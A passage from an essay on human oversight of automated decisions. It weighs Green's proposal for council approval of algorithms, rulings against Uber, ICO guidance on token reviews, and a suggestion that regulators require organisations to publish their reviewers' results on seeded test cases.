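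Approval in advance cannot do everything a reviewer does. A council can decide whether an algorithm is good enough in general, but it cannot know that one driver has an innocent explanation or that one patient's file justifies a test. Van Terheyden needed somebody to read his records. Green partly accepts this, because he does not want to remove people from decisions, only to stop agencies from assuming that their presence is enough.

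Oversight rules also don't have to shift blame to the reviewer. The Amsterdam court ruled against Uber, not the employees who had reviewed the accounts, and the ICO holds employers responsible when hiring managers approve rejections without properly checking them. If an organisation is responsible for token reviews, its leaders have a reason to pay for real ones. The older kind of rule requires only that a person be involved, which encourages leaders to hire someone just to approve the machine's decisions.

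Green's remedy also has weak points. His first round of tests uses members of the public, but experts show less automation bias in realistic versions of their own work, so the tests could reject a review step that would have worked with experts. An elected council may also approve a system that mainly harms people with few votes. But his demand for evidence does not depend on the rest of the plan. A regulator could require any organisation that relies on human review to publish its reviewers' results on seeded cases, including how often they overturn correct answers. If an organisation cannot do this, the regulator could treat its decisions as automated.
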